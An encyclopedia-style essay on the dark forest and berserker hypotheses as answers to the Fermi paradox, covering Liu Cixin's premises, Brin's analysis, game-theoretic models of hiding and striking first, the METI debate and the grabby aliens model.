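# The dark forest answer to the Fermi paradox and what it implies for superintelligent AI

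## The dark forest hypothesis and the berserker hypothesis

The dark forest hypothesis is that many civilizations exist but stay hidden, because any civilization that others find risks destruction. It is a proposed explanation for why humans have found no sign of other civilizations. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, who compares each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a forest among other armed hunters. Scientists and novelists had already worked with parts of the idea for decades, mostly as the berserker hypothesis, in which self-copying machines spread through the galaxy and kill the civilizations they find. The dark forest also comes up in arguments about superintelligent AI, meaning an artificial system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task, because a civilization old enough to be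 dangerous may well have built one.

### The Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) recounts that in 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of other civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. The strength of the conflict depends on what we expect aliens to do. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012) separates weaker versions of the paradox, which assume only that aliens send messages between the stars, from stronger ones, which assume self-replicating probes. These are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on to other stars.

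If every self-replicating probe makes two more, 37 generations are enough to produce over 100 billion probes, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way by a low estimate. After that, only travel and building time limit the process. The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that such probes would need about 300 million years to explore the galaxy, which is at most 3 percent of its age. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) calls his figure overoptimistic, citing an objection by Carl Sagan and William Newman about the mass the probes would consume. Probes that cannot copy themselves are much slower in small numbers. In the 2009 simulations, four of them took about 12 billion years to cover a quarter of the galaxy. A fleet of 256, each carrying 256 smaller probes, reduced the time to between 40 and 60 million years, so the paradox does not depend on replication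 alone.

### Liu's premises

Liu's argument starts from a conversation in the novel's prologue. In Liu (2015), in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, the English version by Joel Martinsen, the scientist Ye Wenjie suggests to Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist, that he take up "cosmic sociology". She asks him to suppose that the universe holds a vast number of civilizations, about as many as there are detectable stars. Some summaries count that supposition as the first of three axioms, and Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* also speaks of three. In the novel it is only the setting. Luo Ji asks for the axioms afterwards, and Ye gives him two:

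1. "Survival is the primary need of civilization."
2. Civilization "continuously grows and expands", while "the total matter in the universe remains constant".

The argument for hiding still depends on there being others to hide from, and Luo Ji points out that humanity is the only civilization anyone knows of.

Taken strictly, the first axiom means that no gain from trade or friendship makes up for a real risk of extinction. The second sets civilizations against each other in the long run, because civilizations that keep growing on a fixed stock of matter eventually take what others want. This gives them a motive for conflict, but not yet a reason to attack strangers. Ye tells Luo Ji that he will need two more concepts to get from the axioms to a picture of cosmic society, "chains of suspicion" and "the technological explosion". She leaves him to work them out.

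The chain of suspicion is the doubt between two civilizations about each other's intentions, and about what each believes of the other's. Zhang (2024) describes it in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*. Civilization A cannot determine whether civilization B is benevolent or malicious. Nor can A determine whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on without end. Two peaceful civilizations can therefore endanger each other if each suspects that the other might attack out of fear. Talking is of limited help because a hostile civilization would also profess friendship, and a question and its answer take a century to travel between civilizations fifty light-years apart.

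A technological explosion is a jump in a civilization's technology that is fast compared with the time signals or weapons take to travel between stars. Humans made their first powered flight in 1903 and landed on the Moon 66 years later, in much less time than one exchange of messages between stars can take. A strong civilization therefore cannot assume that a weak one will stay harmless. In Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism*, Jeremy Hsu compares the weaker civilization to a ticking time bomb.

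*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers the extreme case of civilizations that travel so close to the speed of light that a year in the rest of the galaxy passes in less than an hour on board. A rival that stays put has thousands of years to develop for every year the travellers live through. To the travellers, any backward neighbour could become deadly almost at once, and the paper argues that this gives them a strong motive either to hide or to destroy possible enemies in advance.

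Under the dark forest hypothesis, a civilization that locates another cannot learn whether its neighbour is friendly, and cannot count on the neighbour staying weak while it waits to find out. Because a mistake could mean extinction, which outranks every other concern, it attacks. Every civilization can follow the same reasoning, so each expects to be attacked once located and keeps quiet. The novel presents this as "the explanation for the Fermi Paradox", in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Dark Forest Quotes*.

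Ye's list omits a premise. Noahpinion points out that the story works only if civilizations are naturally hard to see, so that keeping quiet is enough to stay unknown. Whether this is true depends on how well telescopes can detect inhabited planets, and neither axiom is relevant to that.

### Hiding and striking

The dark forest argument concludes that a civilization should hide and that it should launch a first strike, attacking any civilization it finds before that civilization has done any harm. Either conclusion could be true without the other, though people who discuss the dark forest often treat them as one.

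A civilization could hide without attacking others. It may have no weapon that can reach other stars, or it may have moral objections to killing billions of strangers, and still prefer not to reveal its location. A galaxy in which every civilization wrongly believes that the others would attack is just as quiet as one in which they really would.

Liu's own story includes a case of striking without hiding. After the aliens of Trisolaris shatter Earth's space fleet, five human warships with some 2,000 people on each escape together into deep space. Each crew knows exactly where the other ships are. Their commanders realize that each ship is more likely to survive if it destroys the rest, and none of them can be sure what the others intend. This chain of suspicion is enough to make them open fire. In Zhang's retelling, one captain dies a few seconds before he would have attacked.

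The trilogy also has a long period in which two enemies know each other's position and neither strikes. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the location of Trisolaris to the universe, which would expose Earth too and, he expects, get both destroyed. The threat works until Earth hands the trigger to someone whom the Trisolarans correctly judge to be unwilling to pull it. So even on Liu's premises, the rule "strike whoever you find" has an exception for a victim who can retaliate, although here the victim would retaliate by prompting a stranger to strike.

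*Dark Forest Theory*, a reconstruction of the argument with computer-checked proofs, derives neither hiding nor striking from the two axioms alone, and it needs much weaker extra conditions for hiding than for striking. Hiding would make the sky silent. Civilizations would hide because others might strike them, and strikes would remove those that failed to hide.

### Brin's "Great Silence"

A quarter of a century before Liu's novel, the scientist and science fiction writer David Brin compared the explanations available at the time. In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) began by observing that if ships can travel between stars at speeds far below the speed of light, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the galaxy. He called the lack of evidence for them the Great Silence. He listed every factor on which contact depends and asked which of them could be small enough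 to explain the silence.

The usual starting point is the Drake equation, which estimates the number *E* of places in the galaxy where a technological civilization has evolved and exists now:

$$E = R \cdot f_g \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

Here *R* is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, *f*<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of those stars that are stable dwarfs with planets, and *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of planets per system suitable for life. The next three factors are the fractions of those planets on which life arises, then intelligence, then detectable technology. *L* is the average lifespan of a technological culture.

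Brin objected that the equation counts only the places where civilizations arise, even though a civilization that has settled a thousand systems is easier to encounter than one that stayed at home. According to *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's digest of the paper, he therefore defined a probability of contact, *C*, by adding up contributions from all *E* sites. Each contribution depends on how many neighbouring systems that species has settled, the total number of stars sampled, and a "contact cross-section", which covers approach and avoidance. The number of settled systems depends on how far the species has expanded and how long its colonies last. If colonies endure, the number grows with the cube of the radius of expansion. If they die off quickly, only the outer shell is alive at any time, and the number grows with the square of the radius. Once the expansion has filled the thickness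 of the galactic disc, that shell becomes a ring and the growth is linear.

Silence means that *C* is low. To decide which factor could be responsible, Brin used a principle he called non-exclusiveness, which holds that civilizations will vary in behaviour unless something forces them to be alike. Self-destruction, for example, would have to be close to universal to explain the silence, because if even one in a hundred technological species survived, the survivors would live long and come to dominate the galaxy. The idea that older species keep the Earth as a kind of nature reserve faces a similar problem. In *Xenology*, his popular version of the paper, Brin notes that the galaxy's rotation keeps changing our neighbours. Ten million years after passing through a region where species protect the Earth, the Sun could drift into the territory of one that does not. A lasting reserve would therefore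 need the same policy everywhere, among cultures that can hardly communicate with one another.

Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprinted Brin's conclusion that only two of the proposed hypotheses appeared "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity". He named them "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", and found both depressing. They pass the test because in each, a few civilizations can determine the outcome for all the rest.

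In the ecological holocaust, a species spreads under population pressure and ruins the worlds it settles. Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that such a species could fill the galaxy within sixty million years. The crowded inner systems fight over what is left, as the people of Easter Island did, and the planets they leave behind need tens of millions of years to produce intelligent life again. Many settlers may be careful, but the selfish colonies probably expand faster. This is the shakier half of Brin's finding. He suggested that Earth could be the first such world to recover, but *The 'Great Silence'* objects that giving Earth a special place violates the principle he was using.

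The berserker hypothesis assumes less than the dark forest hypothesis. In the digest's example, one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out self-replicating machines that kill. Life, intelligence and star travel could then all be as common as the optimists think, and the galaxy would still be quiet because civilizations would die shortly after discovering radio.

Brin also inferred, in the digest's section on reasons for avoiding contact, that if deadly probes exist, other civilizations may be cautious about leaking radio waves. This is an early form of the dark forest hypothesis, or at least of its claim that civilizations hide. These civilizations fear a specific threat, a machine that homes in on transmissions, so their hiding doesn't require a chain of suspicion, and none of them has to attack anyone.

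### Berserkers

A berserker, which Brin calls a "deadly probe", is a self-replicating probe that destroys the civilizations it finds. The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's science fiction stories about killing machines, which he began publishing in the 1960s. According to the berserker hypothesis, such machines explain the silence. In Saberhagen's version, as Brin describes it, a civilization releases the machines by accident. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had a paranoid species send them out on purpose, to home in on new radio traffic and bomb its source. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, likewise allows for two origins. Malevolent builders could have made them, but those builders would have to be among the first technological civilizations in the galaxy. Or a random fault in one harmless probe could pass to its copies, like a mutation, without anyone intending harm. Greg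 Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* linked berserkers to the later image of the forest through a character who warns that planets that do not know enough to keep quiet get eaten.

Earth's survival is some evidence about where berserkers could be. Television signals from the early 1950s have travelled about 75 light-years. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten years to cover each light-year, so it could have detected those signals and reached Earth by now only if it started within about seven light-years. A berserker already in the Solar System would not have needed to make the journey. It is therefore hard to believe that berserkers wait at every star and react immediately to radio. A thinner network is still possible, but its defenders need to explain why self-copying machines stopped before they had filled the galaxy.

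*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* treats hiding and sending out berserkers as alternative strategies, and a thought experiment shows how different they are. Suppose a galaxy contains a single berserker fleet, whose builders died out long ago, and thousands of trusting civilizations that arise one after another, unaware of the fleet. Each discovers radio, broadcasts, and dies when the probes arrive. If a new civilization appears every thousand years and lasts for a hundred, then *E* in the Drake equation is 0.1, and at a random moment most likely no one is broadcasting. The berserker hypothesis is true of this galaxy, but the dark forest hypothesis is false, because the quiet stars are empty and no civilization is hiding or suspects that others exist.

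The dark forest hypothesis requires fear to silence practically every civilization, whereas the berserker hypothesis requires only one civilization to build a hostile fleet. If a single trusting civilization began to broadcast, it would end the silence of a dark forest, but a berserker fleet would destroy it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord raise this problem for explanations based on concealment or self-destruction, because a mechanism that catches only 99 percent of civilizations does little to resolve the paradox. Out of a million civilizations, it would leave 10,000 in plain view. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) makes a similar objection to the dark forest hypothesis specifically, that it requires a universal outcome from societies that develop independently.

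A defender of the dark forest hypothesis can fairly answer that hunters destroy any civilization that fails to hide. But this answer relies on the same mechanism as the berserker hypothesis, so the explanation then depends on how reliably someone finds and destroys the civilizations that reveal themselves. Both hypotheses can also be true at once, as in Brin's remark about radio, where a fleet roams the galaxy and the survivors are the civilizations that learned of it in time.

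Liu's characters largely disregard differences between civilizations. Ye Wenjie tells Luo Ji that distance filters out the chaos and randomness in each society, so he can treat civilizations as points, like stars. Luo Ji later goes further, saying in a line that Zhang quotes, "They're all identical." Brin's principle allows this assumption only if something forces civilizations to be alike. The threat of destruction might do so, if civilizations learn of it before they are attacked and if hiding and shooting are the sensible responses.

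## Whether hiding or striking first is rational

The shortest argument that hiding and striking first are both sensible uses two small games, which *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) takes from an earlier analysis. In the first, Earth chooses whether to broadcast or stay silent, unaware that an alien civilization lives at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens hear it and can reply, keep quiet or strike. A strike gives Earth a payoff of −1 and the aliens a positive payoff, *g*, the value of never having to fear Earth. Every other outcome gives both sides 0. Aliens who hear a broadcast will therefore strike, and Earth, foreseeing this, stays silent.

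In the second game, the aliens already know about Earth and move first. If they strike, they gain *g* and Earth loses 1. If they wait, Earth has the same choice with the payoffs reversed, and it would strike. The aliens would strike even if they trusted Earth completely, because they would get *g* by striking and 0 by waiting.

These results follow from the payoffs. A friendly reply is worth 0 to both sides, the same as silence, so Earth could gain nothing by broadcasting even if it knew the aliens were kind. The strike never misses, takes nothing from the aliens' payoff and draws no retaliation from anyone. If launching it reduced their payoff by more than *g*, the aliens would leave Earth alone in both games. Naudé notes that an attacker would be careful in case the strike revealed the attacker's position, but neither game includes a payoff for that.

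The advice to stay silent also changes if contact has some value. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* assumes that some civilizations want a two-way conversation and others want to exploit us. Its solution is to send messages some of the time, at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That rate can be extremely small, but there are so many stars to try that the paper favours sending.

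### The two-player trap

*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) bases its case for striking first on a better premise, that two civilizations could not understand each other by radio. It relies on a view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from their use in a context. A person can learn an unknown language by watching what its speakers do while they talk, but messages that take years to cross space don't show what their senders are doing, so neither side can reassure the other.

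Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis apply a two-player game of the Cold War to first contact. War in that game is "risk-dominant", meaning roughly that it is the safer bet for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful neighbour 2, mutual attack −5, and keeping the peace while the other attacks −10. Mutual peace is the best outcome for both, but a player who thinks the other equally likely to attack or not expects −3.5 from peace and −1.5 from attacking. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties who would both prefer peace fight out of fear. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous, though they add that a policy of striking first "might be premature".

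Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, find that a strong civilization may attack a weaker one if it expects to be overtaken and is unsure of the other's intentions. This is close to Liu's argument from the technological explosion. But the computer scientist Harvey Dam points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) that their simplified model assumes every civilization knows where the others are, attacks arrive instantly at any distance, and a stronger attacker always destroys its target completely. These assumptions remove most of an attacker's reasons to hesitate.

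### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen (2013) argues in *MAD with aliens?* that an interstellar attacker would have to fear retaliation, which gives it a reason not to strike first. He grants that fear of neighbours is reasonable. A 1,000-kilogram spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded, so any neighbour that can travel between stars can also devastate a planet. In 1954, the same logic led an American military study group to brief President Eisenhower on deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. Korhonen holds that fear of retaliation was a major reason why no such war happened.

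Striking first is difficult partly because the attacker's information is old. Even if the galaxy holds a million evenly spread civilizations, neighbours are about 200 light-years apart on average. The attacker sees its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons need at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target may have settlements throughout its planetary system, or ships on the way to other stars. Liu's technological explosion makes a strike less reliable, because a neighbour that develops fast enough to be frightening is also hard to destroy with certainty.

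An attack that left a few thousand survivors would not give the attacker lasting safety. If their numbers grew by 1 percent a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen, who makes this argument, miscalculates the time as a little over 700 years.

There could also be witnesses. Civilizations that the attacker has never detected, perhaps including colonies of the victim, might see the strike and decide that its author is too dangerous to leave alone. Korhonen combines these risks into a single probability of punishment, *R*:

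$$R = 1 - p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$$

The four factors are, in order, the probabilities that the attacker has identified every essential target, that its weapons hit them hard enough, that the victim can never retaliate, and that no other civilization is both able and willing to step in. An attacker who is 95 percent sure of each still faces an 18.5 percent risk, and at 90 percent the risk is 34 percent. For comparison, he cites a study that treats the loss of any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia, though even the ten largest American cities hold only about 8 percent of the country's population.

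The formula overstates the danger by assuming that every failure leads to a counterattack. If only one in ten did, the risk at 95 percent confidence would be less than 2 percent. The formula also leaves out the risk of doing nothing. An attacker who thinks its neighbour 30 percent likely to destroy it one day might accept a risk of 18.5 percent to prevent that. Korhonen partly answers this by arguing that a civilization gains no security from attacking if it is too advanced for its neighbour ever to harm. The civilizations with a motive to strike are therefore mostly those with reason to fear a counterattack.

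Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, also thinks that stronger civilizations might notice an attack, just as a hunter who shoots a child in Liu's forest may bring more skilled hunters looking for whoever fired. Yu therefore recommends hiding but not striking, and advises a civilization that discovers another to reduce its contact with the outside. This is more consistent than Liu's version, because a civilization that fears strangers enough to avoid sending radio signals should also worry about what a strike would reveal.

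A strike that nobody can trace would escape this objection. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) includes a game in which many civilizations learn of a dangerous planet and any of them can destroy it anonymously. Each gains *v* if the planet is destroyed but loses *c* if it launches the strike itself, so each would prefer that another did it. As the number of civilizations grows, the probability that at least one of them launches approaches 1 − *c*/*v*. If *c* is a tenth of *v*, that probability approaches 90 percent, even though almost every civilization holds its fire. The case for hiding can therefore survive even if few civilizations strike first, provided that attackers can stay anonymous.

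Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that a crowded galaxy weakens the case for striking first. If we found one civilization nearby, we should infer that there are many more we have not found. Since none of them has attacked us, something probably restrains them, and we need not attack the one we found. The paper does not identify this restraint. The argument is weaker if the others haven't noticed us, and the incentive to strike first disappears only if both sides assume that the other is unlikely to attack, which Liu's chain of suspicion gives us reason to doubt.

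### Attackers who do not know who else is there

Dam studies how far advice about striking holds when a civilization may have neighbours it does not know about. In his model, an agent has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Another agent that it has not observed might attack it, help it, or destroy the neighbour it has located.

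Dam's main example favours striking, because the agent knows that its neighbour will attack at every later step. The agent has a 0.9 chance of surviving a step in which no one attacks it. The neighbour's attacks each succeed with probability 0.99, and the agent's strikes with probability 0.9. Dam counts three steps, the present one and the next two. The agent is present for the first and has a 0.9 chance of reaching the second whatever it does, since no attack takes effect before then. Its chance of reaching the third is about 0.73 if it strikes and less than 0.01 if it neither strikes nor hides. Striking yields 2.63 expected steps and doing neither yields 1.91, a difference of 0.722.

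The worst case for striking is an unobserved party that would have destroyed the neighbour anyway, and that protects the agent if it held its fire but attacks it if it struck. Doing neither then yields almost 2.8 steps and striking almost 1.9, so the agent loses up to 0.9 steps by striking. If *w* is the probability that an unobserved party acts at all, striking is sure to stay the better choice only while

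$$w \le \frac{0.722}{0.722 + 0.9} \approx 0.445$$

Up to this limit, the agent can strike without assuming anything about what unobserved parties would do. Beyond it, striking may still be better, but the agent needs a reason to think those parties would not punish a strike or reward restraint.

The limit falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred. Even a successful strike leaves the agent with a one-in-ten chance of perishing at each step, so the advantage of striking cannot exceed about eight steps, whereas a powerful protector could add almost a whole step for every step of the horizon. The limit falls steeply only because such protectors are possible. If no one would help, it is about 0.47 at all three horizons. Distance also raises the limit, to 0.768 over six later steps if the nearest unobserved party is so far away that its reply takes five steps.

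Dam says that the results "recommend no course". Advice not to strike is similarly limited, and he constructs a case in which unobserved enemies make striking safer. The strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks first. This makes a stronger enemy less sure of finding the agent alive, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. The agent expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and for 1.97 if it neither hides nor strikes. The example is contrived, but it shows that the possibility of unobserved parties is not always a reason to refrain from striking.

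Of the sixteen treatments Dam examined, ten assume that all the players are known, including those of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and of Kuusela and Roy. Dam did not select the sixteen by a rule, so the count does not measure the literature as a whole. Naudé makes the same assumption. The assumption fits the dark forest badly, because Liu's universe is full of undetected civilizations. Someone who believes the hypothesis should think it fairly likely that one of them would act, and so cannot use a two-player game to show that striking first is rational.

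### The debate over sending messages

Hiding is already a practical question because humans can choose whether to send messages. Deliberately sending signals to other civilizations is called METI, or messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, while listening for theirs is called SETI. Williams (2026), in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II*, counts the Arecibo message of 1974 as the first interstellar attempt at METI. The astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a simple picture of humans and their planet, encoded in 1,679 binary digits, toward the star cluster M13. The cluster is more than 20,000 light-years away, so no reply could arrive for over 40,000 years.

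Even Brin, one of the best-known opponents of METI, considers that message harmless in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. He objects to later attempts to attract attention. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent several such messages from a large dish in Crimea. In 2017 METI International, led by Douglas Vakoch, sent messages toward a star only about 12 light-years away.

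Zaitsev accepted the dark forest hypothesis's claim that nearby civilizations are silent because they are afraid, but he defended sending messages because he thought somebody braver has to coax them into talking. Brin replies that civilizations older and more powerful than ours may be quiet because they know something we don't. An attacker could strike without an invasion fleet, by aiming a fast antimatter rocket at the Earth or using a probe already in the Solar System to steer asteroids toward us. Brin does not call any of this likely. He wants experts from many fields to hold an international discussion before anyone transmits on humanity's behalf, and in 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs, including Brin and Elon Musk, signed a statement asking for one. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute objects that such a discussion could end only in a permanent ban, since no level of risk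 is acceptable if the outcome might be lethal. Brin answers that a permanent ban is impossible because powerful transmitters will soon be privately owned.

The physicist Stephen Hawking also warned against seeking contact, fearing that aliens might come to plunder the Earth. Brin finds this far-fetched, and Korhonen explains that it would make little sense, because a civilization that can live aboard ships for long voyages must already recycle nearly everything it uses and could get raw materials more easily in its own planetary system.

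Vakoch and other supporters of METI answer that aliens able to reach us could already have picked up our radio leakage, so a deliberate message adds little danger. Brin responds with a calculation by Shostak himself, which found that television and radar signals from the 1980s, Earth's noisiest decade, could not be detected very far into space unless someone kept enormous antennas aimed exactly at us. Brin also quotes the former diplomat Michael Michaud, who said that people who send messages "want their efforts to have consequences", which they could hardly expect if the messages changed nothing. But a message can have consequences without revealing our location, because it tells listeners who already know about us that we want to talk.

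Newer evidence favours Vakoch's side for some observers. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports a Penn State analysis of NASA's communications with its spacecraft from 2005 through 2024. A distant observer on the line from Earth through Mars would have been inside one of the beams sent to Mars 77 percent of the time. These beams are narrow, so they expose us to observers near the plane of the planets' orbits but miss most of the sky. In Planetary Radio's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023), the astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argues that no one can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. If he is right, neither side can settle the dispute by estimating the aliens' intentions.

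The rules are voluntary and mostly concern what to do after a discovery. The newest are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) includes a late draft, which says that researchers should consult the United Nations and other international bodies about any reply to a confirmed detection, and that no one should reply in the meantime. Kuper's *Don't reply! IAA, SETI agree to alien contact protocols* describes the ratified version the same way. The Academy (2026) says more than 350 people were involved in the revision. Garrett and colleagues invited that many to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses.

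A rule about replies does not restrain people who send a message without having received one. Brin helped draft an earlier protocol that included a request for these people to consult others first, and he complains that the request was removed in later committee meetings.

### Whether a planet with life can hide

A more basic limitation of radio silence is that Earth's oxygen reveals the presence of life. Living things have kept the atmosphere rich in oxygen for more than a billion years, and Brin accepts that an advanced civilization could detect this from fairly far away. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, so an observer 1,000 light-years away cannot yet have received any of our broadcasts, but could have detected the oxygen long before humans existed.

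Hunters that destroy every living planet they find would have had ample time to destroy Earth, so Brin concludes that such hunters almost certainly do not exist. Others might tolerate life and strike only when technology appears, but Korhonen considers this strategy deeply flawed. A very old civilization could have placed automated sentinels in most planetary systems, and by waiting for technology it would let its victim become dangerous before attacking it.

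Radio silence therefore protects Earth only from hunters that fear technology but do not closely watch planets they know have life. Such hunters are more plausible if living planets are very common and technology is rare. There would be too many worlds to watch, and a quiet civilization's planet would look like the many that have only microbes or forests. If living planets are rare, a hunter could watch each of them, and staying off the radio would do little to hide us.

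## Whether universal hiding could explain the silence

Even if hiding is the prudent choice for every civilization that can manage it, the sky stays silent only if almost none of them fails. If 99 percent of a galaxy's 10,000 civilizations hide, 100 remain visible, and finding one of those would end the Fermi paradox. For an even chance that none is visible, each civilization would have to hide with a probability of about 99.993 percent. A civilization also fails to hide if it changes its mind after a million years of quiet, or if its colonies reveal themselves.

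Some astronomers call explanations that break Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness in this way the "monocultural fallacy", a term Kipping (2026) repeats in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Humans, the only civilization we can check, also fit the hypothesis poorly because they have made little effort to hide. LessWrong's *dark forest theories* counts this as evidence against it.

### Destroying the visible ones

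The best reply is that hunters destroy whoever fails to hide. To use invented numbers, if civilizations last a million years and 10,000 exist at once, a new one appears every century. If 1 percent are careless, a careless one appears every 10,000 years. If the nearest hunter is 1,000 light-years away and its weapon travels at half the speed of light, a careless civilization is visible for 3,000 years, 1,000 while its signals reach the hunter and 2,000 while the weapon travels back. On average, 0.3 careless civilizations are then visible at any time, and the chance that none is visible is about 74 percent. With a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, the average rises to 1.1 and the chance falls to 33 percent. The reply can therefore work, but only if hunters are near, have fast weapons and are always willing to shoot, and there are good reasons for a hunter not to shoot.

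We probably wouldn't notice the destruction if the victim lived on one planet. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released about 10<sup>23</sup> joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. The light of the victim's sun would hide a strike of that size from anyone watching from another star. Destroying a victim with settlements around several stars would take a longer campaign, and such a victim would have been easier to see beforehand.

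The destroyers are harder to hide. To catch every careless civilization, they need to watch the whole galaxy and have weapons within reach of every star, and anyone who can do that could also settle it. *dark forest theories* argues that if killer probes always succeed before their victims reach the stars, the hunters had no need to hide, and hiding could not save the victims, who might not even have radio yet. It adds that if a probe fails, the survivor knows it has been found, has no reason left to hide, and expands. The first argument overlooks probes that react only to signals, against which silence would help. The second is a serious objection because a single failed probe would be enough to end the silence.

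Such failures seem likely. Kipping cites a study by Duncan Forgan, which found that probes built to prey on other self-replicating probes do not meaningfully reduce their numbers. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) simulated civilizations that grow, send out colonists and fight over 200 habitable planets. Small civilizations survived in large gaps between the colonies of dominant ones, whose colonies ran out of colonization attempts or suitable planets nearby. The simulated civilizations do not hunt for signals, so the result applies more to conquerors than to Liu's hunters.

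### A motive for the strong to hide

A defender of the dark forest hypothesis therefore needs a reason for powerful civilizations to stay hidden too. Chris Reiss and Justin Feng offer one in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025). Their travellers move so close to the speed of light that any rival seems to them to develop almost at once, but their ships are fragile. A 100-kilogram object would hit a ship with roughly the energy of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The ship can hardly swerve, because if it accelerates gently enough for a human crew, it can move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of galactic time. Anyone who knows its course could destroy it by scattering debris ahead of it.

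This is a better motive for hiding than a general fear of strangers, because it applies even to a civilization far ahead of its neighbours. But it applies only to civilizations that travel this way. Reiss and Feng also note that an unpredictable course would reduce the danger, so such a civilization might need to hide only its routes. Hiding its existence would be difficult anyway. By their figures, accelerating one ship with the mass of a kilometre-sized asteroid takes up to 10<sup>22</sup> watts, which they imagine beaming from installations at stars along the route. At that power, accelerating about 38,000 such ships at once would use the Sun's entire output.

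### How few would have to escape

Kipping calculates how many expanding civilizations it would take to fill the universe. In his model, they appear at a constant rate per galaxy, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and each spreads in a sphere at a fixed speed, leaving no room inside it for observers like us. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Ten times as many would have filled 99.9 percent. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half.

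If the average galaxy has had 10,000 civilizations, one exception per million galaxies is one civilization in 10 billion. Practically all the others would have to be restrained by fear or killed because of it, in galaxies that have no contact with one another. So far there is no sign of an exception. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* cites a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization uses more than 85 percent of the starlight.

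But observers like us could arise only where no expanding civilisation has arrived yet. Any such observer would see an empty neighbourhood, even if much of the universe were already occupied. The grabby aliens model starts from this premise.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a grabby civilization as one that expands fast, visibly changes the space it fills and prevents new civilizations like ours from arising there. A civilization counts as quiet if it does not expand fast, does not last long or does not visibly change its surroundings. The paper's model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe.

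We seem early because of the "hard steps" that lead from dead matter to a civilization. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that some of these steps, perhaps including the origin of life, take far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, with average times *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is roughly

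$$P \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

Biologists use the same power law for cancer, which typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long, so most civilizations should arise in the distant future around small, long-lived stars. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humanity among the earliest 11 percent of civilizations. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity would be in the earliest 1 percent.

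Hanson and colleagues argue that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a civilization like ours has to appear before they arrive or not at all. It could not arise later, in the long future around small stars, so our early appearance is no longer surprising.

The model has three parameters, *k*, *n* and *s*. The chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given region by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>, unless another has already reached that region, and all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed *s*.

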